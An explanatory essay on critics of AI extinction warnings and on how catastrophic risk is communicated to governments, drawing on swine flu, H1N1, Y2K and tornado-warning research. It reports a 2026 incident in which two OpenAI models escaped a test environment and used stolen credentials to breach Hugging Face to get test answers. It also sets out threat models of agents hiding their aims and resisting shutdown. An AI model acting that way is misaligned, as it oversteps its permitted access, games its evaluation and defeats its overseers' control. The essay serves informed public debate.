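# Criticism of AI extinction warnings as alarmist, and how to communicate catastrophic risk to governments

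## The warnings, their critics and the officials they address

An extinction warning is a public statement that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction. These warnings long came mainly from philosophers and a small circle of researchers. Since 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies have also issued them, including those of OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind. Most people who issue these warnings want governments to act, for instance by slowing AI development or preparing ways to slow it later. Critics say that the warnings are exaggerated, serve the people who make them, or draw attention away from the harm AI already does. Ministers, legislators and civil servants hear both sides, and few can check the technical argument themselves.

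### How people could lose control

The argument behind the warnings is fairly short:

1. Several companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at most intellectual work, including AI research itself. Researchers call a system far beyond human ability a superintelligence.
2. Developers do not write a system's aims into it line by line. They train it by rewarding behaviour that looks right, and they cannot yet reliably tell what it has learned to pursue. Getting a system to pursue what its developers intend is the problem of alignment.
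3. A capable system with the wrong aims would have reason to hide them, gather resources and resist correction, since a shutdown or a retraining would get in its way.
4. If the system were also more capable than its overseers, they might never get control back.

Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who later led safety work at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, filled in these steps in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (September 2026). OpenAI has predicted that it might have the capabilities to fully automate AI research within 18 months; Christiano thinks it could take anything from several months to several years. AI systems would then build better AI researchers, which would build better ones still, a loop called recursive self-improvement. Christiano thinks this loop might produce more progress in algorithms within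 six months than the field has made in almost a decade, and that the result would be superintelligence. He calls the evidence for this "very uncertain".

Christiano worries about the aims of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) because companies train them by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns the most reward. An agent trained this way could end up pursuing something that merely correlates with reward, and could undermine human control and hide what it had done to get it. He expects that people would permanently lose control of a superintelligence built without better alignment, and that "most people could die" as a result.

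He adds that recent incidents show this is no longer only theoretical. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the best documented one, from the summer of 2026. Two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, found an unknown software flaw that let them onto the open internet, and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion before OpenAI had traced it to its own testing. Anthropic also disclosed a similar escape, and the two companies' announcements came about a week apart.

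People disagree about how much this proves. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, argues that such attacks come from a narrow class of agents. Their developers equip them with hacking tools, remove the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests, put few checks on their actions and let them run for days without supervision. He points out that ordinary coding agents do not behave this way, and that OpenAI scanned tens of millions of records of them and found no high-severity incident. Newport also doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. If he is right, the argument fails at its first step, though his doubt is also a forecast. The incident does support the more modest conclusion that models pursued a goal by means nobody had requested and that the barriers around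 them failed.

Loss of control is a different danger from deliberate misuse, in which a person directs an AI system to do harm, such as designing a biological weapon or crippling a power grid. A misused system may work exactly as its user wants. A company can limit misuse by screening its customers and training its models to refuse certain requests, but neither measure helps much against a system that acts on its own aims. Public debate often conflates the two dangers. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes "doom" as a catch-all that covers both.

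### Four terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. If AI systems permanently took control of the world and left most people alive but powerless, that would still be an existential catastrophe. A catastrophic risk is a risk of mass death or damage on a national or global scale, whether or not humanity could recover. An engineered pandemic that killed fifty million people would be catastrophic, but humanity would very probably survive it.

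P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI leads to existential catastrophe, and people often give theirs without a definition or a date. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on the methods behind modern AI, puts his at 10% to 20%. Reports of this much-quoted figure differ on what it measures. Axios reports it as the chance of human extinction, while Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, gives it as the odds of "AI-driven catastrophe", which could be much milder. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". These numbers are not directly comparable because they don't all measure the same quantity.

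A frame is a choice of what to stress when describing a problem, and it suggests a cause and a remedy. Comparing AI to nuclear weapons, for example, brings to mind treaties and inspections. Describing AI development as a race with China suggests that the danger is coming second and the remedy is to build faster.

### The letter and the statement of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter of 22 March 2023, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree to one quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outside auditors to enforce. The institute has counted 31,810 signatures.

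The letter never uses the word "extinction". Its questions include whether people should develop "nonhuman minds" that might eventually replace them, alongside worries about propaganda and lost jobs. Its first reference is a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues on the dangers of large language models. Bender now criticizes talk of extinction, so the division between people worried about present harms and people worried about future ones was less clear in the letter than in later disputes.

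The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published that May, is a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The center, a US non-profit, said that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short statement would make this easier and show signatories how many others agreed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, along with Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, but no leader from Meta signed.

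The center gathered its coalition by keeping the sentence short, but the sentence gives no probability, date, policy or account of how extinction would come about. A signatory who thought the chance was one in a thousand could sign it as comfortably as one who thought it was one in three. An official could learn from it that eminent people took the danger seriously, but very little about what to do.

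### September 2026

By the summer of 2026 the warnings had become more specific. In late July more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

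On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, 27, had worked for about three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. He wrote on the social network X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports Coxon's view that staff at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, while staff at Anthropic had but raced anyway, on the theory that no rival would be as careful. Coxon also wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives tone this down for the press.

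Some readers attributed claims to the post that it did not make. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that Coxon never called the companies' safety work fake. He thought it was inadequate given the pressure around it, and that private companies should not make such a decision alone. He told Axios, for *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared what the race would do to the company later.

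The replies from current employees drew as much attention as the resignation. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes his admission that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to have one. The figure was his own estimate, and Anthropic has published no such forecast. It cannot be based on past frequency, because the event has never happened.

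Samuel Marks, another safety researcher at Anthropic, posted a longer account in a personal capacity. He wrote that developers continue despite the danger partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think they are racing against less responsible rivals. He said their methods can "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour but cannot robustly align them. To the extent that developers have a plan, he wrote, it is to make each generation of AI good enough at alignment to align the next one better than people could. Marks added that more senior employees tend to be more worried, though this is an insider's impression and is not based on a count.

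Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* later collected posts by nine current or former researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, including Coxon. Hinton told the BBC that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable". In his statement on joining OpenAI's board, Christiano put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and said these were subjective beliefs not based on a precise model.

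All of this is good evidence about what some people in the laboratories think. It is weaker evidence about what most of them think, because respondents chose whether to reply, and weaker still about whether they are right. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, makes roughly this distinction in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He defends Coxon against personal attacks and accepts him as a witness to how people at the two companies think, but regards some of his claims as speculation outside his expertise.

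The size of a warning's audience doesn't show whether the warning is right. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, whereas a very similar one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, drew 6.1 million. Lichtenberg points out that the American public had already turned against data centres by September 2026. He also borrows Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade", in which a belief seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. True beliefs can spread this way as easily as false ones.

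### Who the critics are

Critics make three main charges against the warnings. The first is that they are unfounded, because the evidence does not support a serious chance of extinction. The second is that they are self-serving, because talk of an all-powerful product attracts investment and may bring rules that suit the leading companies. The third is that they draw attention and money away from the harm AI is doing now. A critic may make all three charges, and people who agree on a charge can disagree completely about what governments should do.

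Critics of corporate power rely on the second and third charges. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), argues that insiders who speak of extinction are promoting the importance of their own work and the investment it deserves. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, objects to the framing of the debate more than to the figures. He argues that the industry has set the terms and that journalists assume the people who make the technology must know best. The remedies this camp favors focus on the companies' present conduct. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who study technology and society, want regulators to attend to how AI is embedded in society now, including the market power of the largest firms and the public's dependence on privately owned infrastructure.

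Opponents of regulation also suspect the companies' motives but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that OpenAI and Anthropic play up the danger to invite rules that only rich incumbents could afford to follow, and that governments should therefore not write such rules. An official who is persuaded that the warnings are self-serving still has to decide whether to regulate the companies more or less.

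Sceptical scientists mostly make the first charge. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now the head of a new company, AMI Labs, has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). But critics can doubt the extinction warnings and still worry about AI. Marcus thinks the technology is already doing harm and that the focus on the end of the world has made matters worse. He has called for a boycott of OpenAI's and Anthropic's consumer products. Newport wants the companies to stop developing the dangerously equipped agents he describes, and suggests that Congress might act next.

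Bareis and colleagues also make the most systematic case for the first charge. They read 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, found in a September 2024 search, and judged the papers' claims bold and often unsubstantiated. Many of the papers, for example, tie the loss of control to machines becoming conscious or sentient. That criticism of the papers is fair, but it weakens Christiano's argument less, because his argument does not depend on sentience. He also made it in a blog post, which a search of academic journals would leave out.

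### From evidence to policy

A warning goes through several stages before a government acts on it. It begins with evidence, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Someone then uses the evidence to make an estimate, as Hubinger did with his 10%, which takes considerable judgement. A messenger, who has an employer, a reputation and sometimes shares, presents the estimate publicly. The audience, perhaps a senator's aide with fifteen minutes to spare, understands it well or badly and feels alarmed, bored or helpless. Policy comes last, if at all, and may be a law, a treaty, a new testing office or a decision to wait.

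The three charges against the warnings apply to different stages between evidence and policy. Critics who call the warnings unfounded dispute the step from evidence to estimate, and Anthropic's share price is irrelevant to that dispute. The charge of self-interest is about the messenger. The charge of distraction is about the effect on audiences and policy, which one can test by looking at what legislators and the public attend to after they hear a warning. A warning can fail even when none of these charges applies, if the official who reads "10%" takes it to mean "probably not".

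## When a warning is alarmist, and what false alarms cost

A warning is alarmist when it is stronger than the evidence and the stakes justify. A false alarm is a warning that is not followed by a disaster, whether or not it was reasonable at the time. A doctor who orders a scan for a patient with chest pain and finds nothing has raised a false alarm without being alarmist. An alarmist warning can also turn out to be true, as when a man shouts "fire" in a theatre without knowing that the wiring has just started to burn.

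### What critics mean by the word

People who call the AI warnings alarmist may mean that the warnings overstate the probability of extinction, which is a dispute about evidence. Marcus, for example, rejects the idea that AI will kill everyone by 2030.

Critics who call a warning alarmist may mean that its tone is stronger than the evidence supports. According to RealClearWorld (2026), the warnings of early 2026 consisted of "apocalyptic abstractions" and never explained how AI would end the world. Even someone with a sensible estimate can make this mistake, for instance by putting the risk at 3% but writing as though disaster were certain. The criticism applies more to some resignation letters than to Christiano, who lays out his argument step by step.

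Critics who call a warning alarmist may mean that the proposed remedy is too burdensome. Lind (2026), in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, argues that existing laws, with some changes, can handle the threats from AI. He thinks AI should not be regulated as a single technology because it is a tool with separate uses in medicine, commerce and national security. Someone could accept Hubinger's 10% estimate and still agree with Lind about a particular bill, because the bill might not reduce the danger.

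Critics may also mean that such things never happen. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes fear of AI as the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, after the predicted famines of the 1960s and the population fears of the 1970s. This complaint appeals to the record rather than to anyone's judgement, but the record doesn't show that a warning got the probability, the tone or the remedy wrong. If a danger has a 10% chance of happening, then nine times out of ten nothing happens, and the warning may still have been right on all three.

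The lists of failed warnings also tend to be careless. One of the CSIS examples is a pundit who warned in 2019 of a pandemic that would quickly kill tens of millions of people, whereas Covid killed 7 million in three years. But the 7 million includes only the deaths that countries reported. The World Health Organization has estimated about 15 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 alone, so the pundit's warning, made a few months before the pandemic, was roughly right. The economist Jeffrey Miron similarly argues in *Will AI Destroy the World?* that catastrophic predictions about new technologies overestimate harm and underestimate adaptation. But four of his examples are people who made the opposite mistake and underestimated a technology, thinking that home computers, the internet or the iPhone would never matter much.

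### A rule for precaution

Whether a precaution was worth taking depends on what people could know beforehand. Weather researchers study such choices as cost-loss problems. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, describes the structure: a person can pay a certain cost now, for instance by evacuating, or pay nothing and risk a larger loss. For somebody who cares only about the average result, a precaution pays when

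p × e × L > C

where p is the probability of the disaster if nobody acts, e is the share of that risk the precaution would remove, L is the loss if the disaster comes, and C is the cost of the precaution, including any harm it does and any benefits it forgoes.

Suppose a town faces a 10% chance of a flood that would do £50 million of damage, and a barrier would remove 60% of the risk. The barrier's expected benefit is £3 million (0.1 × 0.6 × £50 million). The town should build it if it costs £2 million, even though the flood probably won't come and people will then question the spending. Building it for £4 million would be a mistake, even if the flood did come.

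The formula does not include the outcome. Critics who think the probability is inflated dispute p, and critics of the remedy dispute C or e. Tone is not a variable either, but it affects the listener's estimate of p.

By the same rule, years without a disaster are weaker evidence against a warning than they seem. If ten experts warn of ten unrelated disasters, and each correctly judges the chance at 10%, the probability that none of the disasters happens is 0.9^10, or about 35%. So about a third of the time, an observer would see no disasters and probably conclude that the experts were alarmist, even though each had judged the risk correctly. With thirty such warnings, the probability of no disaster falls to about 4%, so a long enough run without one does count against the experts. This calculation only works if the disasters are independent, and ten people who warn about AI on the same grounds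 have in effect given one warning.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) recalls that Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, declared in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war and that nothing could prevent it. Morgenthau claimed near-certainty, so the absence of nuclear war since then counts heavily against him. Mueller thinks today's warners are cagier, because if humanity is still here in ten years, they can announce that they were 90% right.

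Mueller has a point, because one quiet decade hardly tests a warning of a 10% risk. Someone who starts out thinking that a 10% risk over the decade and no risk at all are equally likely should still give the 10% view about a 47% chance afterward. It is fair to ask people who issue such warnings for smaller predictions that could fail sooner, about what AI systems will be able to do and when. But Mueller's own list is mixed. It includes the claim, common after the First World War, that the next war would wipe out European civilization. That didn't happen, but the war killed tens of millions of Europeans. He also quotes with approval the view that human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to, which is a reason to make that decision.

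### If the loss has no limit

The rule is hard to apply to extinction because L, the loss, has no obvious upper limit if one counts everyone who might live in the future. Any probability above zero would then justify any precaution, however expensive. Critics object that this would let whoever describes the worst catastrophe dictate policy. It would also recommend contradictory actions, since someone can always describe a future in which humanity dies out because it didn't build AI, perhaps in a plague that AI could have helped cure.

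People who give these warnings can reply that they aren't relying on tiny chances, since they put the risk at 10%, 20% or 25%. A risk that large is objectionable even if L isn't infinite. Axios compares the situation to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

L can be finite for AI as well. If we count only the 340 million or so people now living in the United States and value each life at $10 million, a little below the figures US agencies use when they weigh safety rules, L is $3.4 quadrillion. If p is 10% and a law would remove one hundredth of the risk, the law is worth up to $3.4 trillion. A sceptic who puts p at one in 10,000 should still be willing to pay up to $3.4 billion for it.

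This answers the objection as it applies to p, but the same problem can arise if e is very small. Nobody knows whether a licensing law in one country would remove a hundredth of the risk or a millionth, or would increase it by giving a less careful developer the lead. If e is one in a million, the case for the law again depends on a tiny chance of an enormous gain, however sure the warners are of the danger. An official who accepts the 10% estimate, which people in the laboratories base largely on judgement, therefore still needs a reason to think that a particular measure would work. The one-sentence statement of 2023 included no such reason.

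### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases from environmental and health policy that earlier writers had called over-regulation, and checked each against the later science. They counted a case as a false positive only if regulators had acted and there was high confidence that the suspected risk did not exist. Four cases met both conditions. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, including acid rain, and in another third the science was still unsettled. In others, no government had acted, as with the claim that the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine causes autism.

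The count of four out of 88 is low partly because of how a false alarm was defined. The definition excludes public scares that did not lead to a regulation, and every case in which scientists could not rule out the danger. The chapter also appeared in a European Environment Agency report devoted mainly to warnings that governments had ignored. Still, the result shows that each case on a critic's list of past panics needs checking. The four false alarms were a feared return of a corn disease, warning labels on saccharin, the slow acceptance of irradiated food, and swine flu.

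### Swine flu, 1976

In February 1976, laboratories identified a new influenza strain in army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. One soldier had died, and later tests showed that the virus had spread to more than 200 recruits. It resembled the 1918 virus, which had killed 40 to 50 million people worldwide, and nobody under fifty had antibodies to it. Many researchers believed that pandemics came about every eleven years, and the last had been in 1968. David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), recommended vaccinating the entire country, and President Gerald Ford announced in March that the government would do it.

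In a 1978 study for the next health secretary, Richard Neustadt, a scholar of the presidency, and Harvey Fineberg, a physician, reconstructed the decision. Their chapter *Cooper Endorses* traces how descriptions of the risk changed as they moved up the chain of command. Members of the CDC's advisory committee privately put the chance of an epidemic at figures such as 2% or 20%. Sencer's memorandum called it a "strong possibility". When the health secretary, David Mathews, asked for the probability, an official answered "Unknown". Mathews then wrote to the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". Within five days, officials had gone from describing an epidemic as possible to describing it as certain and as deadly as the one in 1918.

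Sencer and Millar (2006) give a somewhat different account in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*. They maintain that the CDC had deliberately played down the 1918 pandemic and compared the threat to the milder pandemics of 1957 and 1968, and that a member of the secretary's staff raised 1918 with the White House.

The programme had a budget of $137 million and vaccinated about 45 million people in ten weeks. The pandemic never came, but doctors noticed cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. Hansen and Tickner give a rate of one case per 100,000 to 200,000 among the vaccinated, compared with fewer than one in a million among everyone else. Officials halted the campaign on 16 December. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and the compensation and legal costs came to about $100 million, roughly what the federal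 government had spent on the campaign itself. The next health secretary dismissed Sencer.

The decision does not seem clearly alarmist given when it was made, in March, and Hansen and Tickner judge that even with hindsight it was not obviously wrong. The 1968 pandemic had cost the United States about $3.9 billion in deaths, illness and lost work, and the 1957 one about $7 billion. On the generous assumption that the vaccine would have prevented half of such a loss, spending $137 million made sense if the chance of a repeat of 1968 was above 7%, or of a repeat of 1957 above 4%. Some of the advisers' private guesses were above these thresholds and others below. Using the eventual bill of around $225 million raises the thresholds to about 12% and 6%, while allowing for another 1918 lowers them.

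The warning was harder to defend by the summer. British researchers had given the virus to six volunteers, and four developed minor symptoms. A study in monkeys also suggested that the disease was mild, and no second outbreak had appeared anywhere. A warning that was reasonable in March can become alarmist by August if nobody revises it to reflect evidence like this.

In their chapter *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that Sencer combined the decision to make the vaccine with the decision to begin mass vaccination, though he could have separated them. Manufacturers had to start within weeks, before farmers slaughtered the roosters needed to produce fertilized eggs, but the decision on mass vaccination could wait. The government could have made the vaccine, stored it, and decided in advance what would trigger its use, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Neustadt and Fineberg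 also wanted officials to ask at the outset what evidence would make them change course, and what they would do then. Sencer's side objected to storage because in 1957 influenza had already spread widely when doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses. But leading sceptics in the states told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and vaccinated within two months.

Governments can likewise prepare to slow AI development without slowing it now. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked for tools to slow development later, and building those tools costs far less than an immediate slowdown.

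Sencer and Millar still think it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake, though they concede that the decision to start vaccinating deserves serious debate. Sencer was defending his own record. Beyond the financial cost, *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza* describes lasting effects on people's willingness to seek vaccines and a loss of public confidence in official decisions.

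### H1N1, 2009

When another new swine influenza virus, H1N1, spread from North America in 2009, the WHO declared a pandemic on 11 June. That August, the US President's science advisers described a scenario with up to 90,000 American deaths and 1.8 million people in hospital. They called it "a plausible scenario" and "not a prediction" (Scientific American, 2009). The CDC described a worse scenario, with hundreds of thousands of deaths over two years if the vaccine and other measures failed, but did not expect it, according to The Spokesman-Review's *CDC warns of 'worst case' flu*. The CDC later estimated that the virus killed about 12,500 Americans in its first year.

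European governments were left with large stocks of unused vaccine. In June 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a body of European legislators, said the response had wasted public money and caused unjustified fear, and criticized the WHO for its secrecy. The same month the *BMJ*, a medical journal, reported that experts who had helped write the WHO's guidance on stockpiling antiviral drugs had taken money from the drugs' manufacturers. Critics also noticed that shortly before declaring the pandemic, the WHO had edited a description of pandemics on its website to remove a reference to enormous numbers of deaths.

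The WHO appointed an outside committee, chaired by Fineberg, to review its conduct. In 2011 the committee reported that it had found no evidence of malfeasance or of commercial influence on the decisions. But it faulted the WHO for keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret during the crisis and for handling conflicts of interest badly. It also criticized a definition of "pandemic" based on how far a virus had spread, regardless of how severe it was. Most of the public took the word to imply severity. Mathews had also conflated spread with severity in 1976.

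The WHO was right that a pandemic had begun when it declared one, but its wording led people to expect something worse than what happened. Because of its secrecy, people who suspected an ulterior motive could not check. Calling the pandemic "mild" can also mislead. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths worldwide, but a research team led by the CDC later estimated between 150,000 and 575,000.

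### The year 2000

Programmers had stored years as two digits to save memory, so many computers would read "00" as 1900. From the mid-1990s, companies and governments paid to find and correct the affected code. The consulting firm Gartner estimated the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $600 billion. On 1 January 2000 almost nothing went wrong, and many people decided that the effort had been a swindle.

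New Year's Day 2000 would have been quiet whether the Y2K repairs had worked or had never been needed. To tell which, we have to look at places that made fewer repairs. The economist John Quiggin argued that much of the money was wasted, because countries and small businesses that had prepared little fared about as well as those that had spent heavily. But the late starters benefited from software that suppliers had already corrected, and many of them depended less on computers. Faults that were missed could also do harm. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women for months and gave more than 150 of them wrong risk results for Down's syndrome.

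The fault was real, and people probably overspent on fixing it. People who warn about AI should expect the same argument. If governments impose safeguards and no catastrophe follows, some people will credit the safeguards and others will say there was never any danger. The best evidence will come from systems that ran with few safeguards, like the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and somebody has to collect it beforehand.

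### Covid and the climate

Both sides of the AI argument cite Covid. RealClearWorld rejects a comparison between AI now and the first weeks of the pandemic because hardly anyone was talking about Covid before it upended society, whereas everyone is talking about AI. But the amount of talk doesn't affect how likely a catastrophe is. Public health experts had warned of a pandemic for years, yet most governments were unprepared.

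Others remember Covid as the overreaction. They often cite the Imperial College London report of March 2020, which projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody changed their behaviour. People did stay at home and later got vaccinated, so the lower actual toll doesn't show that the projection was exaggerated. Even with those changes, the United States recorded more than 1.1 million Covid deaths. One can think that the virus deserved the alarm and also that some of the measures, such as very long school closures, did more harm than good.

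Climate warnings are the other common comparison. The Spectator Australia's *AI Armageddon has replaced climate change hysteria* (2026) mocks Al Gore for predicting that the Arctic's summer ice would be gone by 2014. In his Nobel lecture of December 2007, Gore mentioned two studies. One put the date less than 22 years away, and the other warned that it could come in as little as seven. People later remembered the earliest date as a forecast, much as "strong possibility" became "will" in 1976. Gore is partly to blame, because he chose to publicize an outlier. The ice was still there in 2014, but its September extent has shrunk by roughly 40% since satellites began to measure it in 1979, so the failed date doesn't discredit the trend.

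### Do people stop listening?

False alarms would do much more harm if each one made people more likely to ignore the next warning. US tornado warnings are the best place to check whether this happens, because about three in four are false alarms and the rate varies from place to place.

In 2009, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter analysed US tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004, accounting for each tornado's strength and how much notice people had. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries were 14% to 32% higher. A strength of the study is that it counted real casualties rather than asking people what they would do, but some unmeasured difference between the places could explain part of the result.

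Later research is less clear. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and matched their answers to their counties' warning records. The actual share of false alarms did not predict whether people had taken protective action. People had little idea what the share was and overestimated the warnings' accuracy. Those who believed that false alarms were common were *more* likely to act. The survey relies on people's memories of their own behaviour. The false-alarm share also varied little between counties. The average county's share was close to 88%, and nearly a third of participants lived where every warning in five years had been false, so the survey can't show how people would respond to a service that was usually right. The earlier studies that Lim and colleagues review conflict. Joseph Ripberger and colleagues, for example,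 found in 2015 that false alarms and missed tornadoes both lowered trust in the National Weather Service.

Experiments can vary the rate of false alarms directly. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked participants to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but failing to salt before a frost brought a large penalty. A computer gave them advice, which was wrong more often for some groups than for others. Participants made worse decisions when the rate of false alarms was very high or very low, but reducing it slightly made no significant difference. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that there were 354 participants and quotes the researchers' conclusion that the cry-wolf effect was significant and moderate in size. People followed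 the advice more and made better decisions when the forecast included a probability of freezing.

*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, a study that used a similar game, suggests why. Flat recommendations worked well for persuading players to carry on as usual, but probabilities worked better for persuading them to take an unusual precaution, because a forecast of a 30% chance doesn't look wrong when nothing happens, as a flat "act now" does. Forecasts that gave both a recommendation and a probability kept most of the benefit of each.

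The people in the weather studies were not ministers deciding whether to pass a law. Sheltering from a tornado takes half an hour, and by evening everyone knows whether the warning was right. A law to slow AI could cost billions, and we may not learn for decades, if ever, whether it was needed. The weather research does give some reason to think that an occasional false alarm is survivable and that stating the odds reduces the damage. But the 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign is a closer guide to what one large, expensive false alarm does to an institution.

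### AI predictions with dates on them

Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong. For example, Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still want radiologists ten years later.

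Hardly any prominent predictions of extinction have carried a date that has passed. The 2023 letter asked for a six-month pause but did not claim that disaster would come within six months. Hinton said that year that AI smarter than people would arrive in five to 20 years, which means as late as 2043. Critics often treat a call for regulation as though it were a forecast. Some of those calls do deserve criticism as policy. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, proposed outside audits and a duty to pause or withdraw untrustworthy systems for models trained with as few as 10<sup>23</sup> computing operations. At least one model that anyone could download already exceeded that threshold.

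The usual example of a false alarm about AI is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI at first released only a small version, citing the danger of misuse. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Meanwhile, newspapers had written about an AI "too dangerous to release", a phrase that people kept repeating. OpenAI was worried about fake news, spam and impersonation, not extinction. The precaution delayed one model by nine months, so by the rule above even a small chance of preventing serious misuse would have justified it. The episode damaged OpenAI's credibility, mostly because newspapers reported a stronger claim than the company had made.

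"AI 2027" is a harder case. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published this month-by-month scenario in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027, and in one of the two endings it kills nearly everyone by 2030. They had picked 2027 as the single most likely year, but their median estimates, the dates by which they thought the event had a 50% chance of having happened, were later. Kokotajlo's was 2028. In December 2025 the group published a new model that put the full automation of coding several years later than the old one had, and critics took this as an admission of failure.

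Neustadt and Fineberg wished Sencer had changed his forecast when the evidence changed. The year in AI 2027's title had not yet begun, and by September 2026 OpenAI was predicting that it might be able to automate AI research fully within 18 months, which would be early 2028. Still, AI 2027 had a date in its title that was earlier than most of its authors expected. Readers were bound to hold them to it, and an official who planned around 2027 because of the title would have had cause to complain.

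Reassurances can also be wrong. The Spectator Australia's May 2026 column argued that AI companies needed no further regulation to make them careful, because a rogue chatbot that escaped from their laboratories would destroy their businesses. Two of OpenAI's models escaped from a test that summer, but this did not put the company out of business.

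## Where extinction probabilities come from and whether they can guide policy

A town considering a flood barrier can estimate the probability of a flood from river records. No such records exist for human extinction caused by AI, yet people's estimates of its probability range from almost zero to more than 90%. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on any of these numbers.

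"AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy", an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic: counting how often similar events have happened, deducing the probability from a reliable model of the causes, or asking people to trust the forecaster's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these works for extinction by AI. They don't object to such forecasts as research or for a company's private use. But they think a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people an explanation, and that an expert's guess doesn't provide one.

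### Past frequencies

Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers. Forecasters call such a set of cases a reference class. For extinction by AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build a superintelligence or would lose control of it.

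They seem right about the event as a whole, as their own comparison with asteroids shows. No one has seen an asteroid end a civilization, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know roughly how frequency falls as size increases, so they can estimate how often large ones happen. The break-in at Hugging Face was a small loss of control, but nobody knows how many small losses of control to expect for each large one.

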